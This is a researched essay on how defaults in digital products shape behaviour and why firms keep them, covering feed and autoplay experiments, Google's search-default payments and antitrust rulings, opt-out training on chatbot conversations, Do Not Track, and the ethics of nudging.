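During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test the default ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). They gave more than 20,000 consenting users of each service either the usual ranked feed or a chronological one for three months. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both services.

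On both services, participants saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. Meta's emergency measures around the election had altered the ranked feed, so the comparison may not apply to the feed people normally see.

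*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested switching feeds in both directions. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became more conservative on several current issues. Those who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in the other direction.

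The researchers trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so those users kept seeing the activists' posts after the ranking was switched off. Switching off a default doesn't necessarily undo its earlier effects, so an experiment that only switches it off can miss them.

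Both experiments assigned people to a feed instead of letting them choose one, so they measure the default's effects but can't show how many people would have kept the chronological feed given the choice. Less time spent on a service doesn't answer that question either, because people could have found the new feed less compulsive or simply less interesting.

### Autoplay and automatic renewal

With autoplay, viewers have to act to stop watching rather than to continue. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. Viewers can turn autoplay off, but only in the browser version.

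*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a trial with 76 regular American viewers, none of whom had turned autoplay off before. Half, chosen at random, turned it off for 10 to 17 days, and the others left it on. The researchers obtained viewing records from Netflix and compared each group's viewing during the trial with its viewing over the previous six months, when participants had watched about 50 minutes a day.

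Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. Viewing sessions in that group became nearly 18 minutes shorter relative to the control group. The pause between programmes grew by only 24 seconds on average, so the pauses themselves saved little time, but people seem to have used them to stop watching. They came back to Netflix about as soon as before.

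The size of the effect is uncertain. To judge what counted as unusual viewing, the researchers divided the six months into 164 overlapping periods, each as long as the trial, but these include only about 16 that don't overlap with one another. Participants also knew they had turned autoplay off, which may have made them more conscious of how much they watched.

The viewers' answers give mixed evidence on whether the default harmed them. Before the trial, 95 percent said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84 percent said they watched a reasonable amount. Yet 62 percent disagreed with statements in favor of content playing automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. After the trial, without knowing the results, they were divided over whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effects. For some of them, it was probably a low-value setting that they didn't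 know how to change, especially as 92 percent usually watched on a television, where the control does not appear.

A subscription that renews automatically also continues until the customer acts, but this default costs the customer money. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023) randomly varied whether a large European newspaper's cheap trial subscription became full-price unless the reader cancelled, or ended unless the reader renewed. Just after the trial, the automatically renewing offer produced more paying subscribers, as expected from customer inertia.

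But about a quarter to a third fewer readers took the trial if it renewed automatically. Many apparently expected to forget to cancel, so they stayed away. These readers resemble the self-aware procrastinators in the economic models more than the naive ones, and their caution limits what a company can gain from such a default. People can only protect themselves this way if they see the default in advance, which is easier for a reader deciding whether to subscribe to a newspaper than for a Netflix viewer who has never opened the settings page.

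### When asking is enough

The search experiment gives the clearest comparison between asking people to choose and letting them try the alternative first. Asking Bing users to choose a search engine raised Google's share among them by 14 percentage points. Paying them to use Google for two weeks added nothing to that, since they already knew what it was like. Google users stayed with Google when asked the same question, but a third of those who had used Bing for two weeks then chose to keep it. Economists call a product whose quality people can judge only by using it an *experience good*. An active choice about such a product can accurately reflect people's preferences even when those preferences rest on a mistaken guess about its quality.

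Tracking is different because it has few effects a person would notice, so she can't discover by trial whether she minds it. Most people refused tracking when Apple asked them, without any trial period, and Farronato and colleagues changed the rejection rate just by showing or hiding a button. An easy choice may also be enough for autoplay. Anyone who has watched television or a DVD knows what it is like to start the next episode by hand, and most of the Netflix viewers already had reservations about the default. That trial did not include a simple prompt on the television screen, which would be an obvious next experiment.

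Where people do need experience, a temporary default can provide it, but those who dislike the result will stay with it unless they are asked again later. In the search experiment, people who were not asked again ended up using Bing nearly twice as much as those who were. The question must also come when people will answer it. Participants in the banner study closed more than a fifth of neutral banners without choosing.

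A trial can also change the preference it is supposed to reveal. Over half of the people who chose to keep Bing said they had got used to it, and users who tried X's ranked feed ended up following different accounts. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, Bing's market share was almost the same whether people were assumed to have learned that it was good or merely to have formed a habit. The benefit to consumers was somewhat smaller if getting used to one search engine made the other less pleasant to use.

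## Company decisions and court records: why firms keep settings that serve users badly

Users can change a default for themselves, but only the company can change it for everyone, and the company has its own gains and losses to consider. It can profit from a setting even when its users lose far more than it gains, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose an app has 10 million users, and 70 percent of them keep any default. One setting earns the company $2 more per user a year when it is on, so turning it on by default brings in an extra $14 million a year. If 0.1 percent of all users dislike the setting enough to leave, and each was worth $200 to the company, it loses $2 million.

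| Effect of making "on" the default | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | 7 million × $2 | +$14 million |
| Lost customers | 10,000 × $200 | −$2 million |
| Company's net gain | | +$12 million |
| Loss to users who keep the setting | 7 million × $5 | −$35 million |

The company keeps the default even though its users lose nearly three times what it gains. Their $35 million loss affects the company's decision only if they notice it and react, for example by leaving or complaining. The default would stop being profitable if 0.7 percent of users left, seven times as many as in the example.

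In principle, both sides could do better. The company could turn the setting off for anyone who paid $3 a year, which would leave the user $2 better off and the company $1 better off. But people who have never noticed a setting won't pay to be rid of it. (The example also assumes that the setting harms everyone who keeps it, which is rarely true of a real one.)

### Google's payments for search defaults

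Some of the best public figures on what a default is worth come from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states filed in October 2020. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers a share of its advertising revenue to make its search engine the default on their products. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used these contracts to illegally maintain monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results.

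The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out the judge's main findings. Google's payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be able to make another search engine the default in its Safari browser while still receiving a share of Google's revenue. Google refused to pay unless it remained the only default.

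About half of American searches went through the search boxes and apps that these contracts covered, and another fifth went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves. Users could switch, but Mehta found that they rarely did and that many didn't know there was a default search engine. According to his 2024 opinion, Google's modelling in 2020 projected that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple replaced it as the default.

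It may seem odd to pay billions for something a user can undo in a settings menu. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, offers an explanation based on the fact that search engines improve as more people use them. In his model, becoming the default raises a search engine's market share by

*σ* / (2(*t* − *η*))

if the amount of advertising stays the same. Here *σ* is the cost of switching away from the default, *t* is how strongly users' tastes differ, and *η* is how much a search engine gains in quality from having more users. Suppose *σ* is 0.1 and *t* is 1. If extra users bring no improvement, the default adds 5 percentage points. If *η* is 0.8, it adds 25 points, because each person who stays makes the default search engine better and its rival worse, which persuades others to stay too.

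The court record supports the idea that Google had a large data advantage. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. But the size of *η* is disputed. When Allcott and colleagues simulated giving Bing access to Google's click data, market shares hardly changed.

Google's default suits most people, even though it looks self-serving. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's argument that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue. Both reasons may be true, but the revenue would give Apple a motive to keep Google even if another search engine served users better. Hovenkamp accepts that making the leading search engine the default nudges most people toward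 the one they would have picked anyway. The Bing experiment supports this, since most Google users stayed with Google when asked to choose.

In Hovenkamp's model, users are more likely to lose through weaker competition. A search engine that is hard to leave can show more advertisements or collect more data before people go elsewhere. Mehta's opinion describes a 2020 Google study that found the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This resembles the invented example, where a loss to users hardly affects the company because so few of them react.

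### The remedy and the appeals

In September 2025, Judge Mehta declined to order Google to sell Chrome or stop paying for defaults. Picker's (2025) course materials, *Antitrust Fall 2025*, reproduce the contract terms the ruling forbids. Google may not make revenue sharing conditional on a partner keeping its products in place for more than a year, or stop a partner from also distributing a rival's products. The judge also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and it lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

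Mehta acknowledged that if payments continued, browser and phone makers would have a reason to stay with Google because it could pay the most. He allowed them anyway, because a ban might hurt those companies and, in turn, affect other markets. He also thought that makers of AI products were now in a better financial position to compete for defaults than traditional search engines had been, and said he might reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

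Both sides appealed in early 2026. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict. The Justice Department argues that Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban before weighing the harm to Google's partners. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

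The court had not scheduled a hearing when the Justice Department filed its brief on 21 October 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides had jointly asked for one as soon as 9 December. At the start of December, therefore, the appeals were undecided and the judgment still allowed Google to pay for defaults.

### What documents from a lawsuit can prove

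A lawsuit can force a company to hand over contracts, accounts and internal studies that it would not otherwise publish. These records are strong evidence of what the company paid, what it demanded in return and what its employees expected. Google's payments, for example, show that it thought the defaults were worth at least $26.3 billion in 2021, but not how much of that value came from people who would have preferred another search engine. Judge Mehta found that the payments gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine, and part of the value may have come from that or from keeping rivals small.

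The figure of one half is the share of searches that went through the defaults in Google's contracts. It doesn't measure the effect of those defaults, because many of the searches were by people who wanted Google. The court had to decide whether Google had shut out competitors, and it could do that without working out what each user wanted.

Internal forecasts are weaker evidence than payment records. Google's projected loss of 60 to 80 percent of searches was an estimate of something that had never happened. In the desktop simulation by Allcott and colleagues, Google lost about 44 percent of its searches when Bing was the default. The two figures are for different devices, so both could be right.

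The surviving documents may also be unrepresentative. The Justice Department, citing Mehta's opinion, accuses Google of destroying employees' messages for years after it had a duty to keep them, and of training staff not to create "bad" evidence. If so, the absence of a memo about harm to users is little evidence that employees never discussed it. The surviving documents became public largely because a lawyer on one side found them useful. The trial had 4,598 exhibits, and an opponent can quote one employee's blunt email as though it were company policy. TikTok's figures on its 60-minute limit, which became public through Kentucky's lawsuit, have the same weakness.

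### Conversations as training data

A default can also bring in data, which a company may value as much as money. Chatbot developers can train later models on people's conversations. King, Klyman and colleagues write in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that developers admit they have already collected as much English text from the web as they can, so their customers' conversations have become an attractive source.

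Until August 2025, Anthropic used a customer's conversations to train its Claude models only if the customer had opted in, as Wheeler (2025) records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. On 28 August, it announced that it would use them unless the customer opted out. Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the data would help it detect harmful content more accurately, flag fewer harmless conversations, and make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. If a customer allowed training, Anthropic would keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

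Existing users saw a pop-up, which The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes as having a large black "Accept" button and a small, easily missed training switch that was already on. Users could put off the decision until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, but after that they had to respond before they could keep using Claude. The design combined opt-out with active choice, because everyone had to respond, but anyone who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to training.

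The Decoder called this a dark pattern, and Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* called it a "quiet change". "Quiet" seems unfair, since Anthropic emailed its users as well as showing them the pop-up. The criticism of the switch is harder to answer, because Anthropic presented the update as giving users a choice but did not mention in the text of its announcement that the switch was on by default. The announcement did include a picture of the pop-up. The company's reasons for wanting the data also do not explain why agreement should be the default.

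One possible justification for training on users' conversations by default is that each person's conversations improve the model for everybody. A user who supports this gains almost nothing by opting in herself, so an opt-in setting might collect too little data even if most people approved. But a company that cared only about beating its competitors would choose the same default, and its stated reasons can't show how much each motive counted.

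Other companies have made the same choice. ChatGPT's setting that allows training on users' conversations is on by default, according to The Decoder. King and colleagues examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on conversations by default, some without offering an opt-out. They meant to analyse the policies in force in May 2025, but their description of Anthropic fits its later policy better.

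GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, followed in 2026. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that from 24 April, the company would train on what individual users typed into its coding assistant and on the assistant's answers, unless users opted out. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said data from real use makes the models better. In an internal test with data from Microsoft employees, programmers had accepted more of the assistant's suggestions. GitHub kept the settings of people who had already opted out.

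Neither Anthropic nor GitHub applied its new default to business customers. A large firm has lawyers who read the terms and can take a contract worth millions elsewhere, so the vendor would take its losses into account much sooner than an individual's. There is also an innocent explanation. Firms handle trade secrets and their clients' data, and often can't let anyone train on them.

### Microsoft's Do Not Track default

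A company may also want to protect its users but find that other companies won't cooperate. Do Not Track was a signal that a browser sent to ask websites not to track the user. It did not block anything, so it worked only if the recipients chose to respect it. They had a lot to lose by doing so, because advertising firms build profiles from what people read, watch and search for, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) explains in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*.

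In February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the main American advertising trade groups, agreed to respect the Do Not Track signal if users had explicitly chosen to send it. That May, Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the signal by default. In October, the alliance said its members could ignore signals sent by default, because the browser's maker had chosen to send them, not the user. Microsoft stopped sending the signal by default in 2015.

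Microsoft's default put advertisers at risk of losing the data of every Internet Explorer user who never changes a setting. Microsoft earned far less from online advertising than Google did, so it could offer privacy as a selling point at little cost.

The advertisers were right that a preset signal is weak evidence of what a user wants. But by the same reasoning, people who had never turned tracking off hadn't agreed to it either, and the industry kept tracking them. Internet Explorer users who did object to tracking lost the most, because websites couldn't reliably tell their signal from a preset one. Apple avoided this problem in 2021 because it controlled the advertising identifier on its phones and could withhold it from any app whose user refused tracking.

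Website owners who don't want AI companies to train on their pages now rely on a similar signal, usually a line in robots.txt, a file of instructions for programs that collect web pages. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. When the company that hosts or powers a site refuses training by default, 60 to 95 percent of its sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners have to turn it on. The gap is very large, but it can't be attributed to the default alone because the companies have different kinds of customers.

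On the Czech list, such defaults account for 78 percent of refusals. An AI developer could object, as advertisers did in 2012, that most of these site owners never made a decision. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets on its users' behalf "delegated consent". This time the default favours content owners over the companies that want their content, and European law gives the refusal a legal force that Do Not Track lacked.

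### Short tests and low opt-out rates

A company can also misjudge its own interests, particularly if it relies on short tests. Suppose the company in the invented example tries its new default on 100,000 users for two weeks and leaves another 100,000 on the old one. If the new default drives away an extra 0.1 percent of users a year, about four extra people will leave during the test. If 1,000 people in each group would have left anyway, chance alone will often produce a difference of 40 or more.

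Even at the break-even rate of 0.7 percent a year, only about 27 extra people would leave in two weeks. A default that loses money over a year could therefore easily pass the test, while the extra revenue or viewing time might be visible within days. A longer test would help, but it would also delay a change that looks profitable.

Measuring engagement can also mislead a company, because people may spend less time on a service when it serves them better. OpenAI reportedly stopped sending free users' questions to its slower reasoning models because fewer people were using ChatGPT each day. Users may have disliked waiting, but the number of daily users does not show whether the slower answers were more useful.

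Users who think an opt-out switch does nothing have no reason to touch it, and a manager may mistake the resulting low opt-out rate for satisfaction. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, a 2026 study of privacy controls in chatbots, found that some participants were unsure whether opting out of training really stops it. Just seeing the switch made some participants worry that the company was using their data.

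Others don't know there is anything to opt out of. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media complaints about AI, quotes a person who was "completely horrified" to discover that a platform had supplied two years of users' posts for AI training. Complaints like this can't show how common the experience is. A short survey of users could, but a manager whose own results depend on a high participation rate has little reason to commission one.

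### Defaults that nobody chose or that are hard to change

Some bad defaults, like the zeroes left in Word's settings file, earn the company nothing. Mistakes like that can last for years if the company hears no complaints.

Another complaint in *Move Fast and Mend Things* comes from a person whose privacy settings kept reverting after major updates, and who had started keeping a dated list of every change. The user can't tell whether the company reset them on purpose or the update failed to carry them over. A company has less reason to look for a fault that brings in data than for one that cuts data off.

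Other defaults survive because people have come to depend on them. Microsoft Excel automatically turns text that looks like a date into a date, which is convenient for most people but used to corrupt the names of genes such as MARCH1 and SEPT2. In 2016, Mark Ziemann and colleagues checked genetics papers that came with Excel gene lists and found these errors in about a fifth of them. Geneticists eventually stopped waiting for Microsoft to change the default, and in 2020 the committee that names human genes announced that it had renamed 27 genes.

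In 2023, Microsoft let users turn the conversion off but left it on by default. That was probably the right decision for Excel users as a whole. Most people who type "1 Mar" want a date, and a new default would have disrupted their work to help a much smaller group. Microsoft's long delay in offering the off switch is harder to defend, because the switch would have inconvenienced nobody.

### When a company gives way

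Bad publicity can lead a firm to change a default quickly, because people learn about a loss they had not noticed. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for things they have seen before. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new range of computers. Security researchers pointed out that an intruder could read the stored history, and within three weeks of the announcement Microsoft had made the feature opt-in. Recall had not yet been released, so Microsoft had no existing revenue from the default to lose.

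OpenAI withdrew a feature in 2025 for similar reasons. King and colleagues describe how search engines could index conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, until a public backlash led the company to remove the option. Users had to tick a box to make a conversation searchable, so this was not strictly a default, but many had apparently not understood what the box did. Amazon had a similar practice for its Nova chatbot, but removed the user's name.

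Competition helps users only if they compare products on the setting that affects them. Claude's policy of training on conversations only if users opted in once distinguished it from ChatGPT, and customers who cared about privacy could have chosen it for that reason. But customers also choose chatbots by the quality of their answers, and companies that train on conversations by default get more data to improve those answers. If most people notice the answers and few notice the training setting, competition gives every company a reason to turn training on by default.

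## Ethical arguments and opinion surveys: when setting a default is acceptable

A streaming service that leaves autoplay on to increase viewing is acting in its own interest, while an employer that enrols new staff in a pension plan by default may be trying to help them. Both rely on people keeping the default. Thaler and Sunstein offer the best-known defence of deliberately relying on this tendency.

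In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue that a planner may steer people toward what is good for them as long as those people can refuse. Their example is a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or guess what they would pick on their own. Sunstein and Thaler think nobody would defend the random order or the fattening one. Guessing often fails because what customers pick depends on the order, so the remaining option is to arrange the food for the customers' good.

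Their case rests on three claims: someone has to set a starting point, people stay free to leave it, and it should make them better off. The later book *Nudge* adds that people themselves should judge whether they are better off. The first two claims hold for autoplay, because the service must either start the next episode or wait when one ends, and the viewer can stop it. The third is less clear, since viewers in the Netflix trial disagreed about whether the default served them.

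### Whether someone has to choose for others

Something must happen when an episode ends, but the company could let each viewer decide by asking once, after the first episode, and applying the answer from then on. Sunstein and Thaler call this "coerced choosing" and argue that it is also paternalistic, because some people would rather not choose. Sunstein's *The Ethics of Nudging* develops this point, arguing that some nudges respect autonomy by letting people save their limited time and attention for what matters most to them.

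The strength of this reply depends on how many questions there are and how hard they are. Answering a cookie banner on every website would take minutes each week, while answering one question about autoplay would take a few seconds. But a program can't ask about every setting, so it needs defaults for most.

Sunstein and Thaler also argue that a planner often can't follow people's preferences because those preferences don't exist until someone asks. In one study they describe, law students would give up a median of $6,000 in salary for two extra weeks of holiday. When the law gave them the weeks by default, they wanted $13,000 to waive them. In another study, researchers asked people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying on the road. People who first saw £25 would pay at most £149, while people who first saw £75 would pay at least £232.

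These examples involve things few people have ever priced. Sunstein and Thaler limit the claim to a range of reasonable options, since no default would persuade most workers to save 99 percent of their pay. Autoplay is far more familiar, so many viewers probably have an opinion about it, and a company could ask them.

Someone who has to set a default can still do so for good or bad reasons. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a 2010 essay by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. They accept that influencing a choice must be permissible if nobody can avoid doing so, but add that influencing it deliberately still imposes one person's will on another. Nobody had decided that Word's autosave should be off, whereas a company that keeps autoplay on after measuring its effect has made a decision it should be able to defend.

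### Freedom to leave

Sunstein and Thaler say that the most cautious forms of their approach place only a trivial burden on people who want something else. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), a review of 61 articles reporting experiments, counts leaving a default as burdensome if it takes more than a minute, costs more than about a euro or is impossible for some people.

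Small obstacles to changing a default can strongly affect how many people keep it. In one laboratory experiment, 34 percent of people accepted a preset donation when they could change it without effort, and 59 percent did when they had to solve small puzzles to change it. In another study, parents had to phone to change their child's preset school lunch. All of them kept the default when it was the unhealthy menu, and 98 percent did when it was the healthier one. Lemken doubts that either figure reflects what parents wanted, and argues that a default this hard to leave should not count as a nudge.

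The freedom to leave a default also does little for people who don't know they have it, which may be why so few people in Medicare left bad drug plans. Lemken therefore separates defaults that people see on a form or screen from those built into their surroundings. Guests at one buffet weren't told that anyone had decided how to offer butter, but they ate 0.7 packets each when it was on display and 0.3 when they had to ask the staff for it.

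Autoplay has features of both. The countdown is on the screen, and the viewer can cancel it with one press. But at the time of the Netflix trial, the setting to turn autoplay off was not available on televisions, so viewers could stop the next episode but might never learn that they could turn the feature off.

Lemken suggests that low visibility matters less for frequent choices, because people learn from the results. Viewers encounter autoplay often, but learning from it is hard because someone who stays up late can't see when she would have gone to bed without the countdown.

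### Better off by whose judgement

The test of whether people are better off by their own judgement does not specify which judgement counts. In a reply to the economist Robert Sugden, Sunstein asks whether to use people's actual views, which may be uninformed or biased, or the views they would hold if they were fully informed and unbiased.

Sugden questions the claim that people want to be nudged. By Sunstein's account, Sugden sees two ways to read the test. It could apply to people with self-control problems, but that covers only a narrow range of cases. Or it could refer to *latent preferences*, the ones people would supposedly have if they reasoned well. The planner then has to decide what good reasoning would lead them to want, which Sugden considers plain paternalism. Sunstein disagrees. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), Hausman, like Sugden, rejects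 these "purified" preferences as a standard, because behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of the options.

This creates a difficulty for Sunstein and Thaler, because preferences too unformed for a planner to follow may also be too unformed to show whether the planner chose well. Their 2003 article partly avoids the problem by proposing that planners measure the costs and benefits of outcomes, such as illness, instead of what people say they would pay. That works better for obesity than for television, where an extra episode may be a pleasure or a waste of time.

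In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) considers a nudge less worrying if it corrects ignorance, inertia, weakness of will or a reluctance to think about something unpleasant, such as one's own death, and so brings a person's actions into line with what she wants overall. He considers it more worrying if she has good reason to think she is an exception to the usual pattern, or if only other people benefit.

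By this standard, turning autoplay off by default helps a viewer who planned to go to bed after one episode and slightly inconveniences a viewer who planned to watch three, since she has to press a button twice. Turning it on by default spares her this but makes it harder for the first viewer to stop when she planned to. The company can't tell from a single episode which kind of viewer is watching.

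Planners can also be wrong. Sunstein and Thaler compare an inexperienced investor to a chess novice who would play better with some hints, but critics such as Riccardo Rebonato point out that the people giving the hints have biases too. *Nudge and Democracy* (Farrell, 2011) summarises an argument Farrell made with Cosma Shalizi that the main problem with nudging is weak feedback, not coercion. People notice a tax and may complain about it, but if they never notice a default, the official who set it gets no sign from them of a mistake. A 2006 Cato Institute article similarly argues that the public can monitor taxes and bans more easily than attempts at persuasion, which governments have a strong incentive to misuse.

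Sunstein and Thaler concede that government poses real and sometimes serious risks, but reply that the freedom to opt out reduces the damage from a confused or ill-motivated plan. This is true when people opt out of defaults that suit them badly. In Medicare, people hardly responded to how bad their plan was, so the freedom to opt out protected few of them.

### Reasoning and manipulation

Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, which concerns the options a person has, from autonomy, which is "control over their own evaluations and deliberation". A default leaves the options unchanged but may push a person toward one of them without giving her a reason to choose it.

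Hausman and Welch compare a law that punishes drivers for not wearing a seat belt with an imagined subliminal message that makes television viewers brush their teeth. Drivers know about the law and decide to obey it, while viewers brush their teeth without knowing why. The law limits people's options more, but Hausman and Welch think the message may be the greater threat to people's control over their own lives.

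Bovens illustrates the loss of control with a car radio. People will add an expensive radio when they buy a car, but wouldn't pay the same price for it the next day. When someone points this out, they typically try to become consistent, which suggests that they had been following a rule they don't endorse. Similarly, few viewers would endorse a rule of watching another episode because five seconds have passed.

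Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that nudges preserve people's agency because they preserve freedom of choice, and that people always choose within some choice architecture. A service that stops after each episode also relies on inertia, which then favours stopping. Hausman and Welch partly agree. They object less when a person's decision would have been just as distorted without the nudge. They also object less to cooling-off periods and required choices, which counter common errors without favouring an option. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that both sides have a mistaken view of the mind and that nudging need not be manipulative or disrespectful.

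Whether autoplay is manipulative depends partly on the definition of manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle defines it as trying to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the manipulator's own standards, for example by making something seem more important than the manipulator thinks it is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making.

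These definitions require different evidence. On Noggle's view, it matters whether Netflix's designers wanted viewers to continue when the designers thought those viewers had better reason to stop. Internal documents might show that. On the other view, it matters what viewers notice, which a survey could measure. Viewers can see the countdown, but they may not notice its effect on how long they watch.

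N. Craig Smith, Daniel Goldstein and Eric Johnson proposed in 2013 that the ethics of a default depend on why it works. According to Lemken, they thought a default respects autonomy if people see the choice and stay because switching isn't worth the effort. If people take the default as advice, it may mislead those who know least about the subject. If it exploits a bias, it reduces their autonomy. The distinction is sensible but hard to use, because a default usually works for more than one reason. Lemken tried to classify the defaults in his review by how they worked, but gave up.

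### Learning and responsibility

People who rarely have to decide may become worse at deciding. Bovens compares nudging to a teacher raising her voice to get attention. It works at first, but she may have to shout ever louder, and more of the children might have listened if she had never started. He calls the possible result of nudging "infantilisation". Schubert (2015) raises a related worry about agency, which he treats as separate from autonomy. He defines agency as a person's capacity to make herself, over a lifetime, into someone who acts for her own reasons.

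Bovens says infantilisation would be hard to detect, and he doesn't claim that it happens. A link between paternalistic policies and irresponsible citizens could mean that the irresponsibility came first. Nudges may also have the opposite effect, if people acquire a taste for saving or healthy food and keep the habit elsewhere.

The objection has more force for pensions than for autoplay, because a person may need to revise her savings rate several times in her life, while pressing a button to start the next episode teaches very little. Turning autoplay on by default could give viewers practice in resisting temptation, but that would be an odd reason for a company to make stopping harder.

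### Whether disclosure weakens a default

If the trouble with a default is that people don't notice its influence, whoever sets it could tell them. Bovens distinguishes announcing the use of a technique from making each use recognisable. If a government announced that it broadcasts subliminal messages, viewers still couldn't spot one. He asks only that a watchful person be able to recognise each nudge, because he expects more openness to make nudges less effective. They "work best in the dark", he writes. *The Power to Nudge* (2017) raises the related worry that nudging gives governments a power that citizens can't control.

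Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested Bovens's prediction with an imaginary *advance directive*, a form that states what treatment a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. The unpaid volunteers were Carnegie Mellon University graduates and *New York Times* readers, and their average age was about 50. The article gives two totals for the volunteers, 758 and 1,027. The form listed five life-prolonging treatments, such as a feeding tube. For each one, either accepting or declining was already ticked, and people could also leave the decision to someone else.

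Some volunteers learned about the defaults before they filled in the form, and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with no answers ticked in advance. The table shows how often, on average, they declined a treatment.

| Form | Declining was the first default | Accepting was the first default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
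| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |
| Second form, told before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8 points |

The default still affected people's choices when they were warned, but its effect was about two fifths smaller. This smaller effect was statistically significant only for the average and for one of the five treatments, dialysis. On a more general question, over three quarters of every group preferred comfort to a longer life whichever default they had, so the default mattered only where people's views were less firm.

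The warning told people that the researchers had divided them into two groups with opposite defaults, so they had little reason to take the ticked boxes as advice. For the same reason, the experiment did not test what happens when people learn that someone chose a default to steer them.

In a 2018 study, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues tested whether telling people about a default weakens its effect. Participants could give part of a €10 fee to a climate fund. Lemken reports that they gave an average of €1.82 with no default and €2.95 with a default of €8. They still gave about €3 when a message added that the default might influence them, or that its purpose was to encourage larger gifts. An earlier version of the paper called the findings on the first message "somewhat inconclusive".

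Later studies mostly agree that disclosing a default does not weaken it. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) found only one study with real stakes in which it did. In that study, disclosure reduced the share of people who gave some of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* (Paunov, Wänke and Vogel, 2019) reports that fewer people opted out when the researchers explained the default in advance.

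*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications, 88 percent of them about defaults. On average, people followed a nudge more often when a message disclosed it. But the difference disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies that also had a group with no nudge. Only those studies can show whether a message changes the nudge's own effect, but there were few of them, so this check is weak.

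The experiments therefore count against Bovens's prediction, but they have serious limits. A disclosure can't change people's behaviour much if many of them miss or misunderstand it. Michaelsen notes that in several of the experiments, only about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third noticed the default without help, and almost 60 percent did when a message pointed it out.

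Many of the experiments also asked people to do the researchers a favour, such as answering extra questions unpaid. Participants could therefore have read a message explaining the default as a polite request from the person who would approve their pay. A streaming service that explained autoplay would not have that influence over its viewers.

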